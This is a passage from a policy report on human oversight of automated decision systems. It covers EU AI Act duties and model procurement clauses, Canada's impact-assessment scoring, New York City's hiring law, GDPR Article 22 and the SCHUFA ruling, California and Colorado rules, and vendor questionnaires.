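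The last item is a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". What counts as safe depends on the service. If stopping the software also stops every payment in progress, a supervisor will hesitate to stop it. The agency could ask for a drill in which a supervisor halts the system halfway through a batch, and for a record of how long the halt took, what happened to the unfinished cases and how staff handled claims by hand until the restart. It should also find out who can press the button, because the agency can't intervene on its own if only the vendor's engineers can reach it.

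Article 14 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, and the logs must identify them. The rule does not apply to police, migration, border and asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Article 14 sets no number of reviewers for other systems, and it sets no minimum time for this check.

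### What Article 26 adds

Article 26 requires reviewers to have competence, training, authority and support. IAPP reports that teams point to an organisational chart as evidence of this and assume that is enough. A chart shows who a reviewer is and who manages her, but showing that she has authority would take other evidence, such as a written right to override and some cases in which she used it without needing her manager's approval.

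For a buyer, the most useful part of Article 26 may be the requirement that deployers use and monitor a system according to the provider's instructions. If the instructions state that a caseworker needs ten minutes for each file, an agency that allows two will find that hard to defend, although it could reply that the same article leaves it free to organise its own resources. If they recommend only "appropriate human review", the agency can defend two minutes as easily as ten. Vendors have a reason to prefer vague instructions, because demanding ones make the product look expensive to run. An agency can counter this by requiring bidders to submit their instructions with their bids and giving points for specific ones.

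The deployer must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 27 also requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance pricing to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. They must describe how they will carry out the oversight measures set out in the instructions, and send the results to the regulator on a standard template. An agency could fill in the template accurately and completely without knowing how many errors its caseworkers catch.

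### The model contract clauses

Public buyers who want these requirements in a contract before the Act applies can start from model clauses. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* explains that a network of public buyers supported by the Commission published the clauses in September 2023 and has since revised them to match the final Act. There is a full version for high-risk AI, a light version for other systems, and a commentary. The clauses are not an official position of the Commission, and IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* notes that neither public nor private buyers have to use them. Some companies still borrow from them. A comparison of the two versions on an Oregon State Bar website quotes the commentary as describing the clauses as "intended to apply until the AI Act is fully applicable", so the postponement has extended the period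 in which they are meant to be used.

Article 7 of the full version, the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), requires the supplier to build in measures that give human overseers the five abilities from Article 14 of the Act, and describes those abilities in nearly the same words. The Act allows for measures built by the provider and measures carried out by the deployer. The model article keeps the phrase "either one or both of the following types of measures" but omits the list of types and describes only what the supplier must do. An agency that signs it unchanged takes on no contractual duty to give its caseworkers time or authority.

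The last paragraph of Article 7 requires the supplier to implement at least the oversight measures in Annex F before delivery, but the template marks this paragraph as optional. The matching paragraphs on transparency and on robustness and cybersecurity are not marked as optional. Annex F contains only a heading and a one-sentence instruction to describe the technical and organisational measures that the supplier will take, so whoever prepares the contract has to write that description.

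Suppose the agency's lawyer writes only one line in Annex F, requiring the vendor to provide appropriate tools for human oversight, including an override function, and to train users. The vendor delivers a button that flags a case for later attention and a one-hour webinar. The agency could object that a flag is not an override, but it would have to rely on the general wording of Article 7 because the annex doesn't specify what the override must do. A year later, an auditor confirms that the button and webinar exist and reports that the vendor has complied. Meanwhile, the caseworkers have asked to see the applicant's documents beside the recommendation, and the vendor has quoted a price for the new screen. If the annex had described that screen, the vendor would have had to supply it at no extra charge, because the clauses allow no additional fee for required work unless the parties agree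 otherwise.

A useful Annex F lists measures that someone can check on the day of delivery, such as the screen, override and log requirements that would suit the insurer's solicitation. Since the annex covers only the supplier's measures, the agency needs a second list for its own, stating how many caseworkers it will assign, how many minutes they will have for each file, and who may halt the system. The vendor should want that list too, because it cannot sensibly promise a result that depends on staff it does not manage.

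Other blanks and options in the full version affect what the agency can find out later. Annex G, for the required levels of accuracy, is blank, like Annex F. Real-time access to the logs is optional, and without it the agency has a clear right to them only at the end of the contract. It could demand some earlier as evidence of compliance, but that is an awkward way to get monthly override rates. The agency may audit the supplier once a year, and again after a substantial modification, and may interview the supplier's staff. These audits cover the supplier's obligations, so an auditor could pass the system even if every caseworker is overloaded.

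The comparison on the Oregon State Bar website finds no structural difference in human oversight between the light version and the full one. However, the light version omits the sections on conformity assessment and audit, so its users get much the same promise with fewer ways to check it. This could affect many purchases. Before the Act was final, the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells, in *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, expected most public purchases of AI to come under the light version, with buyers left to decide which clauses to use and which standards to refer to. He also warned that if the Act let organisations assess for themselves whether a use was high-risk, public buyers could game that assessment to avoid the more demanding version. His *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* calls the revision "really minor" and finds little in the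 commentary on how to apply the clauses in practice, guidance that a lawyer would need to fill in a blank Annex F.

Governments outside the EU have used looser wording in their general principles. The UK government's AI Playbook of February 2025 calls for "meaningful human control" at the right stages, and Australia's AI Ethics Principles of 2019 call on organisations to enable human oversight. The word "meaningful" suggests that the control should have some effect, but any bidder could agree to either phrase.

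### Capability and performance

Most of this wording concerns people's capability to oversee AI. Article 14 and the model clauses require that people be able to catch errors, but do not specify what share they must catch. Other articles arguably fill this gap. Article 26 requires that capable people be assigned to oversight, and the European Commission's *Article 15* requires the system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions.

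The accuracy duty helps, since fewer wrong recommendations leave fewer for the caseworkers to miss. But the declared figure measures the system's accuracy without human review. Suppose a vendor correctly declares 94 per cent accuracy, so 6 per cent of recommendations are wrong. If caseworkers correct a share *c* of the wrong recommendations and mistakenly overturn a share *f* of the right ones, the share of final decisions that are wrong is 0.06 × (1 − *c*) + 0.94 × *f*. With *f* at 1 per cent, about 2.1 per cent of final decisions are wrong when *c* is 80 per cent, 5.7 per cent when *c* is 20 per cent, and 6.3 per cent when *c* is 10 per cent. The last error rate is higher than the 6 per cent that would result from no review.

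It is also not obvious what accuracy is "appropriate". *Article 15*, a list of evidence for that article from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, says that deciding whether an accuracy threshold suits the intended use requires judgement in context. The agency has to make that judgement for its own caseload, and it could reasonably accept a less accurate system if it had good evidence that its caseworkers corrected most of the errors.

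Article 26 makes a high value of *c* more likely but does not require one. "Necessary support" arguably includes enough time for each file, and a regulator might one day adopt that interpretation. No regulator can enforce it before December 2027, so until then a buyer has only the article's text as a guide.

Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, can be read as setting a performance requirement for human oversight. Providers must test a high-risk system before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined in advance. The tests must ensure that the system meets all the requirements in that part of the Act, including Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. The provider therefore arguably has to test people overseeing the system and decide beforehand how many errors they should catch.

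The provider's testing would still be limited, because the provider chooses the threshold and its testers may have had half an hour for each file. Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so it does not cover an agency's decision to employ too few caseworkers. The provider must consider the training and setting it can expect on the buyer's side, but it has to guess at them unless the buyer supplies the details.

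An agency can use Article 9 before it settles the legal question, by asking each bidder what threshold it set for human oversight, who the testers were, how long they had and what they caught. A bidder that tested only the AI model won't be able to answer. The model contract clauses also require the supplier to test against thresholds set in advance and, on request, to test in the agency's own environment. The agency can therefore write its own threshold into the contract and have its caseworkers take part in the test.

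## Rules that apply only if a human is, or is not, involved

The AI Act's oversight duties depend mainly on what a buyer uses a system for. Duties under other laws depend on whether a person takes part in the decision. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, distinguishes two roles of human review in data protection law. Human review determines whether a decision counts as "solely automated", and the law can also require such review.

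In the first role, the reviewer's involvement determines whether a rule applies. Suppose a lender's software refuses 1,000 loan applications a week, and a law gives extra rights to anyone refused without human involvement. The lender hires someone to click "confirm" on each refusal. If having a person present counts as human involvement, the law no longer applies, although the same applicants are still refused.

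Relabelling the tool can have the same effect. *When Is a Decision Automated?* recounts how the UK Home Office defended software that sorted visa applications by saying it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". The Home Office promised in August 2020 to stop using the tool, before a court could hear the case. Vendors have a reason to use similar language, since "decision support" is easier to sell to a buyer who wants to avoid the duties that come with automated decisions.

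### Canada's impact scores

Canadian federal departments must follow their main rule on automated decisions even if they add a human reviewer. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, even if an officer makes the final one. This includes tools that only summarise a client's information for the officer and tools that sort applications by complexity using criteria the system itself defined, so the Home Office's argument would probably have failed in Canada.

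The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires direct human involvement only for riskier systems. Departments give each system one of four impact levels. Systems at Levels I and II may make decisions without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision, and the process must have specific points at which people can intervene. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of proposed amendments, kept the same threshold. Under the proposal, humans at Levels III and IV would also review the system's recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness" and be able to override them, and departments would record overrides and use them to find faults.

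The level comes from a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. In the version dated May 2026, 65 questions about risk give a raw score of up to 169, and 41 questions about mitigation, such as consultations, audit trails and privacy measures, give a score of up to 77. If the mitigation score reaches 80 per cent of its maximum, the tool deducts 15 per cent from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, sets the level: up to 25 per cent is Level I, 26 to 50 is Level II, 51 to 75 is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

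Suppose a department buys a system that recommends whether to award grants to small businesses. Its raw score is 98 out of 169, or 58 per cent, and its mitigation score is 61 out of 77, or 79.2 per cent. It gets no deduction and falls in Level III, so an officer must decide every application. The department then holds one more consultation, which raises the mitigation score to 62, or 80.5 per cent. The system now qualifies for a 15 per cent deduction, which lowers its raw score to 83.3, or 49.3 per cent of the maximum. That puts it in Level II, where it may refuse applicants by itself, although the model, the data and the grants have not changed. The deduction moves a system from Level III to Level II for any raw score from 87 to 99.

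Missing information can also lower the level. Under the tool's instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question selects the option with the lowest score. A system with a raw score of 87 is at 51.5 per cent, just inside Level III. If the vendor won't explain how it trained the model, and the department's "unknown" answers lower the score by three points to 84, or 49.7 per cent, the system drops to Level II. A vendor that withholds information could therefore remove the department's duty to have a human decide. The same instruction works against the department on the mitigation questions, where it needs points. The directive also requires departments that license proprietary software to keep the right to access and test it for audits and investigations, so a department with a properly written contract has a way to find some of the missing answers.

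The deduction is defensible because a working appeal process and well-tested data may protect an applicant better than an officer who signs 240 recommendations a day, and departments need some reason to invest in them. But the 2023 text also required a deputy head, the most senior official in a department, to approve a Level III system but not a Level II system, which gives a project team in a hurry a second reason to look for the missing point. Departments must repeat the assessment before the system goes live and publish the results, which provides some check because outsiders can see how close a project came to the threshold. Some systems score far below it. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps manage a claims workload show a raw score of 30 and Level I.

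### New York City's hiring law

In New York City, an employer's own account of how much its staff rely on an automated hiring or promotion tool can determine whether Local Law 144 applies. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor check it each year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

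The law covers an employer whose written policy gives the tool's score 40 per cent of the weight and an interview and a work sample 30 per cent each. If the employer rewrites the policy so that the score counts for 33 per cent and the interview for 34, it can argue that the law no longer applies, though its recruiters may go on inviting the same people. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that two employers can use identical models and have different legal duties because they describe their hiring processes differently.

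For that study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit. The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

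These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have sent its notices by email, or might have decided that the definition didn't cover it, and nobody without investigative powers can tell which. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. The sample was also largely made up of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or restaurants. But some published statements suggest that employers misread the rule in their own favour. Several told job seekers that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but that alone doesn't exempt a tool from the law.

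Later research found more audits, but still for few large companies. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, while more than 98 per cent used applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. Much of that software may not meet the city's definition, so the gap between the two figures is an upper limit on the share of these companies whose audits might be missing.

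Employers have financial reasons to read the definition narrowly. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation. A published audit showing women or Black applicants passing the tool at a much lower rate could cost more in a discrimination case. Auditors interviewed for a companion study to *Null Compliance* said some clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it.

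In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75 per cent never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

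All 32 companies had published an audit, thereby treating the law as applying to them, so even a perfect review of their documents would have missed employers that had used human involvement to avoid the law. The department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt write that it declined, citing limited resources, to create a process for finding violations that no one had complained about. Complaints are a poor way to find employers that avoid the law through human involvement, because a rejected applicant seldom knows how much weight a score carried.

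### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also depends on whether a human is involved. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only in limited cases, such as with the person's explicit consent, and must then normally let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result. Regulators and judges have made it harder for organisations to avoid these restrictions by adding a token reviewer.

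Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, one click by an employee does not stop a decision from being "solely" automated, so an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 that way. According to the summary in Sourcepoint's *California CPPA adopts final ADMT regulations as Netherlands issues human intervention guidance*, Article 22 does not apply if a person reviews the recommendation and takes other factors into account, but a token gesture is not enough. The Dutch data protection authority took the same view in a consultation paper, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). In its final guidance of July 2025, the authority expects assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

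A buyer can turn the Dutch standard into a requirement for the reviewer's screen. If a lender's model uses income and repayment history, and the screen shows only the score and those two fields, the reviewer has nothing else to consider. The lender would need to show the reviewer something the model did not use, such as a letter from the applicant explaining that she missed two payments while in hospital.

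A person may review some of an AI tool's decisions but not others. In an example from the law firm Ropes & Gray, a recruitment tool screens 500 CVs overnight and lists ten candidates, and the manager glances at the list and invites all ten. Even if she had studied those ten CVs for an hour, nobody would have looked at the other 490. An employer that wants to rely on human involvement would have to show that a person was involved in the rejections, which affect far more people.

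UK law now uses similar wording. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act also relaxed the restrictions on such decisions. Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* advises employers that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Reviewing a sample of rejections a month later would not meet that test.

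In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out another way of avoiding Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies lenders with scores it calculates to predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about her score, and the dispute was over who had made an automated decision about her. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing, while the lender could not explain a score that another company had calculated. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract.

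The judgment affects what vendors and buyers should put in their contracts. A vendor that sells scores can fall under Article 22 because of how its customers use them, even if each customer has a person sign the refusals. The vendor therefore has reason to require customers to weigh other evidence and to ask for proof that they do. Without that proof, a contract clause requiring this would not help much if a lender refused nearly everyone below a certain score.

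The court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Suppose two lenders each refuse 97 per cent of applicants who score below their cut-off. One lender's reviewers sign without reading, while the other's read every file and find that the score is nearly always right. On the court's wording, both lenders arguably draw strongly on the score. That is hard on the careful lender, but it means a regulator need not work out how the reviewers reached their decisions.

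### California and Colorado

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology and Colorado's new law both take effect on 1 January 2027, but their approaches are opposite. *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls their thresholds "vastly different".

Under California's rules, people have a right to know when a business uses automated decision-making technology for significant decisions about them and to get meaningful information about its logic. They can also opt out in some cases, and appeal and request human review, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* (2025). But the law firm ZwillGen explains that the rules' definition of this technology excludes systems whose outputs receive meaningful human review. A business that has people meaningfully review every output is therefore exempt from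 these duties.

Waiving notices, opt-outs and appeals when a human meaningfully reviews a decision rewards good review, but also makes it tempting to exaggerate. Suppose a landlord's software makes 10,000 recommendations a year on rental applications. Careful review at five minutes each takes about 833 hours, while review at ten seconds each takes about 28. If the landlord can pass off the ten-second version as meaningful, it saves some 800 hours and also avoids the other requirements. An applicant who gets no notice is unlikely to find out that a system was involved, so she won't complain about the quality of the review.

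On 14 May 2026, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces the state's 2024 AI Act before that act took effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law applies when the technology "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan, insurance or housing. A pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay it.

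Colorado has no general exemption for decisions that a person reviews. ZwillGen thinks a business might still argue that its system has no material influence if someone reviews every output alongside the relevant inputs and applies independent judgement, but expects the outcome to depend on how the review works in practice. If a landlord spent only ten seconds on each review, the argument would be weak because the landlord's decisions would still follow the software.

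The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* excludes tools that only organise or summarise information for human review. The exclusion does not cover a system that produces a score, ranking, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the decision. A vendor could remove the word "deny" from its screen and deliver a summary that lists every reason for refusing the applicant and none for accepting her. A court might have to decide whether that summary contains an inference. The question would not arise in Canada, because a summary for the officer is enough to bring a system under the directive.

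Colorado also provides for human review after an adverse decision. According to *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), the business must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language within 30 days, and explain how to correct wrong data and request "meaningful human review". If the landlord refuses 3,000 applicants and 5 per cent of them request a review, it has 150 cases to review. At half an hour each, that takes 75 hours a year, much less than carefully reviewing everyone. However, the other 2,850 refusals are not reviewed, and some of them may result from the same error.

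The details were still unsettled in the autumn of 2026. In August the attorney general's office proposed draft rules with a low and a high option for how much influence counts as material. An interim draft of 6 October included a presumption of material influence. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked the office to narrow that presumption and to allow at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

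### Rubber stamps and the cost of enforcement

If a buyer hires a reviewer to approve everything, the result depends on which of these rules applies, and so do the facts an enforcer has to prove to catch the buyer.

| Rule | What a rubber stamp achieves | What an enforcer has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | No escape from the directive, but compliance with the bare requirement of a human final decision | Whether the department answered the questionnaire correctly |
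| Local Law 144 | A plausible claim to be outside the law | How much weight the employer really gives the tool |
| Article 22 | Little, if outcomes still follow the score | Whether the reviewer considered anything else, or how strongly the outcome depends on the score |
| California's regulations | An exemption, if nobody looks closely | What reviewers do with the outputs |
| Colorado's law | Little, if outcomes still follow the output | Whether the output influenced the decision |

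The wording in SCHUFA and in Colorado's law is the hardest to satisfy with a rubber stamp, because a reviewer who approves everything leaves the system's influence unchanged. New York City's wording is the easiest, since an employer can change the weights in a policy document without hiring anyone. California's falls in between, because the word "meaningful" formally excludes a rubber stamp, but the business is the first to judge whether its own reviewers meet that standard and has a lot to gain from judging them generously.

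Canada's approach to scope is the easiest to enforce. Whether the directive applies doesn't depend on the quality of a review, and outsiders can repeat the arithmetic from the published scores. But a department that reviews well gets no relief from the directive. Private businesses would probably resist such a rule more than federal departments, which answer to the government that wrote it.

Influence is hard to prove from outside but fairly easy to estimate from good records. If a landlord's logs show that staff followed 9,990 of 10,000 recommendations and spent a median of eight seconds on each, a regulator can suspect that they barely reviewed them without interviewing anyone. Without logs, it would have to reconstruct individual decisions from emails and memories. A presumption like the one in Colorado's interim draft shifts part of that work to the business, which then needs the records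 for its own defence. Colorado will depend heavily on the presumption, because only the attorney general can enforce the law, individuals cannot sue under it, and until 2030 a business has 60 days to correct a violation unless it was knowing or repeated.

A buyer that relies on human involvement to stay outside a rule should make logs of the human review a condition of the purchase, including which documents the reviewer opened. If the vendor cannot supply them, the buyer would be safer assuming the rule applies and budgeting for the notices and appeals.

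Low influence does not prove that the review is good, though. Suppose a system is right 94 per cent of the time and a reviewer, to look independent, overturns one recommendation in five at random. The buyer could argue that the system's influence is limited, but the share of wrong decisions would rise from 6 per cent to 23.6 per cent. A regulator that looked only at how often staff departed from the system would rate this reviewer above a colleague who read every file and overturned only the 6 per cent that were wrong.

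## What vendor questionnaires ask, and which purchases avoid them

A buyer that wants effective oversight has to find out before signing what a product will let its reviewers see and do. Many buyers ask the vendor in a questionnaire. Some write their own, while others use a shared one, such as the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT) for universities or the *FactSheet for AI Systems* from the GovAI Coalition, a network of US state and local agencies.

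### How a questionnaire works

Suppose the insurer's security team sends a questionnaire to the company that makes the claims system. EDUCAUSE, the higher education technology association that publishes HECVAT, advises vendors in its *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations* that whoever knows the product best should answer. The form may therefore pass between several people before it reaches the staff who write proposals. The person who answers the question on human review may never have watched a claims reviewer work.

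Vendors usually attach evidence to their answers, such as security audit reports or test results. The *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has a section for justifying answers and providing evidence. The *Vendor Generative AI General Questionnaire* (2025), which the US civil liberties group ACLU uses for its own purchases, has columns for "yes", "no" and "not applicable" and a request for copies of all documents on accuracy. The University of Memphis's *Vendor Security Privacy Review Template* requires an executive to attest that the answers are accurate and complete, and to agree to a new assessment every year or after a material change.

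Buyers then score the answers. HECVAT 4, which EDUCAUSE released in February 2025, has 321 questions, 32 of them about AI, according to SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4.0* (2025). SaltyCloud sells software for managing these assessments. Each university can change a question's weight or mark the question as non-negotiable. *Human Oversight for AI Actions*, part of HECVAT Pro's unofficial guide, lists the question on human approval as critical in version 4.1.0, with a weight of ten out of ten.

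Even the top weight has little effect on a vendor's score. If all 32 AI questions applied and had the same weight, a vendor that failed only this one would still score 97 per cent on AI. A university that cares about human review would do better to make the question non-negotiable, although that also gives vendors more reason to answer "yes" with little evidence.

The consequences of an honest "no" can range from having to write a paragraph of explanation to losing the sale. HECVAT 4 requires the vendor to describe what it does instead. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* sends a purchase to legal review if the vendor has not addressed copyright in its training data. One IT director told Johnson and colleagues that she dropped a purchase because the vendor called basic facts about its model's performance "proprietary", which her city's policy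 did not accept as an answer. Other cities went ahead with purchases after vendors fell short, because the staff who reviewed AI had no power to stop them. A vendor that exaggerates when it answers "yes" faces no consequences until somebody checks.

### What the questions on human review cover

Questions about human review can cover its existence, design, operation or measured result. For the claims system, the insurer could ask whether the product has an override button (existence), how the button works and whether it stops the denial letter (design), how often reviewers use it and how long they spend on each claim (operation), and what share of known wrong recommendations they catch (measured result). Good answers on design and operation make effective oversight more likely, but only a measured result can show whether oversight is effective or nominal.

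The table sorts four forms' questions about reviewing or overriding outputs by the most demanding thing the buyer requests in each question.

| Form | Question on human review | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| HECVAT 4.1.0, as HECVAT Pro paraphrases it | Must a person review and approve actions before the AI carries them out? | Existence |
| University of Memphis template | "Human-in-the-loop", as one topic in a list | Existence |
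| GovAI Coalition FactSheet | Can a human overwrite outputs? | Existence |
| GovAI Coalition FactSheet | Do overwritten outputs help to calibrate the system? | Design |
| Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) | What processes exist for escalating or overriding outputs? | Design |
| Purdue University questionnaire | How are humans involved, and how often do they intervene? | Operation |

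Three of the six questions are about existence, two about design, one about operation and none about a measured result. This is a small set of American forms, two of them from single universities, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

The Memphis template makes it easiest for a vendor to say little about human oversight. A single answer box covers "human-in-the-loop", bias testing, explainability and model change management, so a vendor could write three paragraphs about bias and one sentence about human reviewers.

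Some vendors may not have to answer HECVAT's question on human approval, even though review matters a great deal for their systems. The workbook gives vendors different questions depending on whether their product uses machine learning, large language models or both, and the human approval question is in the language-model part. SaltyCloud's list of machine-learning requirements covers training data, access controls and defences against tampering, but not human review. A vendor whose model ranks applicants for admission without generating text could therefore complete the form without saying who checks the ranking. It would still have to answer general AI questions, including whether a university can switch the AI features off.

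The FactSheet includes the question about overwritten outputs twice, each time with a question about whether they help to calibrate the system. That matters to a developer, but a "yes" is not always good for the buyer. If the insurer's reviewer often overturns correct recommendations, feeding her decisions back could make the model worse. Other questions on the form would help her more, such as which conditions make errors more likely, whether users can understand the outputs and how the agency can report poor performance. The coalition also asks vendors for the model's current level of performance, but not for any figures on the people who check the model.

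The coalition publishes a vendor agreement with the FactSheet. When the two documents came out in March 2024, an article from the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2024) called them critical to reforming AI procurement. One of the article's co-authors worked for San José, the city that leads the coalition. Johnson and colleagues describe the agreement as an addendum that cities can attach to a contract. It requires a vendor to plan for AI incidents, remedy them and give the government a way to monitor and audit performance. Most cities in the study planned to adopt only the parts they thought most important.

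Two widely used commercial questionnaires start from controls, which are safeguards such as policies or technical checks. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI-CAIQ pairs each control with questions such as "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" A "yes" is evidence that someone carries out the review, but it doesn't show what the review found. Organisations turn to the questionnaire last, after identifying their AI systems, selecting the controls that fit their role, and putting those controls in place, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026). A vendor that regards human review as its customers' job could leave out the relevant controls at the selection step. The other is the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire from the membership body Shared Assessments. State of AI, an anonymous online wiki, describes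 the questionnaire's AI section as aligned with ISO 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI.

### A more demanding form

Purdue University warns vendors in its July 2026 questionnaire that phrases like "human in the loop" need "a specific role, control, or evidence behind them". Each question comes with a weak sample answer and a strong one. On human involvement, the weak sample is a general assurance that staff oversee the AI. In the strong sample, the AI drafts an email, but the "Send" button stays disabled until a member of staff has edited the text and ticked a box marked "Reviewed". Supervisors also audit 10 per cent of sent emails each month.

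An assessor could verify all of that in a ten-minute demonstration, which is an improvement. But the strong answer still describes only a design, and a busy employee could satisfy it by adding a comma and ticking the box. Supervisors audit only a sample of the emails, after they have been sent. Purdue University's prompt for the "frequency or ratio of human interventions" goes further than anything in the other forms, yet the strong sample answer doesn't state how often staff make substantive changes to drafts.

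Purdue's samples on overriding outputs are less convincing. In the weak sample, a user who gets a bad draft can ignore it and write the text herself, which for a draft email is a complete override. In the strong sample, users can flag a response as harmful or inaccurate, the IT team investigates, and the system pauses if the error rate exceeds 5 per cent in a week. A flag may help later users, but it doesn't override the flagged output. If the error rate is calculated from users' flags, it will stay at zero when staff approve everything, however many mistakes the system makes.

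Some of the strong samples also contain promises that a vendor can't make. In one, the director of admissions retains final responsibility for all decisions, and the email example relies on supervisors who work for the university. Purdue needs this information because it is reviewing a planned use as well as a product, but the form collects it in boxes labelled "Vendor response". A buyer could avoid this by dividing the form and having its own department answer the questions about workload and authority.

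### How much the answers reveal

To test whether questionnaire answers predict what vendors do, a researcher would have to compare them with later audits or incidents. Such comparisons are hard to find, even for security questionnaires, which organisations have used for much longer than AI ones. Much of the evidence is anecdotal. In 2021, for example, a contributor to the *HECVAT* thread on the EDUCAUSE Security Discussion mailing list reported that vendors were refusing to complete the questionnaire, and that one had sent a PDF with its own scores but would not provide the original spreadsheet. The contributor treated refusal as a warning sign and thought these vendors were new to the market or had immature security programmes.

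The best evidence on AI vendor questionnaires concerns what vendors disclose. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted to the GovAI Coalition by October 2025. Two researchers independently scored the answers on a three-point scale for how much relevant information they contained, then resolved their disagreements. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

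Vendors were fairly good at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score on this. They were much worse at reporting performance. Twenty-one FactSheets contained no performance results, and 18 of those referred to a metric without giving a number. Other vendors gave figures that a buyer could not interpret, such as 90 per cent accuracy "based on internal testing". Some answered the performance question with business benefits instead, including a 70 to 90 per cent cut in report-writing time.

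One vendor, asked how its system handles bias, said it managed the problem through "a mandatory human review process". The vendor confirmed that a review exists but did not explain how it addresses bias. If the reviewers are the agency's own staff, the vendor has also passed the work back to the buyer without saying what they should look for.

The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, and several vendors saw theirs as a chance to attract customers. They also worried that competitors would learn their methods from public documents. Companies that build on another developer's model often lacked the information agencies wanted. The coalition's internal checks focus mainly on whether a FactSheet is complete, so they give vendors little reason to be precise.

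These results don't apply directly to every questionnaire. A vendor answering a private buyer under a confidentiality agreement may disclose more than it would in a public registry, especially if the sale depends on it. The scores also measure how much a vendor disclosed, not whether it was true, so a detailed false answer could score higher than a brief honest one. Still, a private questionnaire doesn't remove the legal risk or the lack of information from upstream developers that the interviewees described.

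Better answers help only buyers that can interpret them. A privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department could ask a vendor for its R-squared value, a measure of how well a model fits its data, but could not judge whether the number was good. The insurer would face the same difficulty if a vendor reported that reviewers caught 70 per cent of planted errors. To judge that figure, it would need to know how hard the errors were to spot, how long the reviewers had and how many correct recommendations they overturned.

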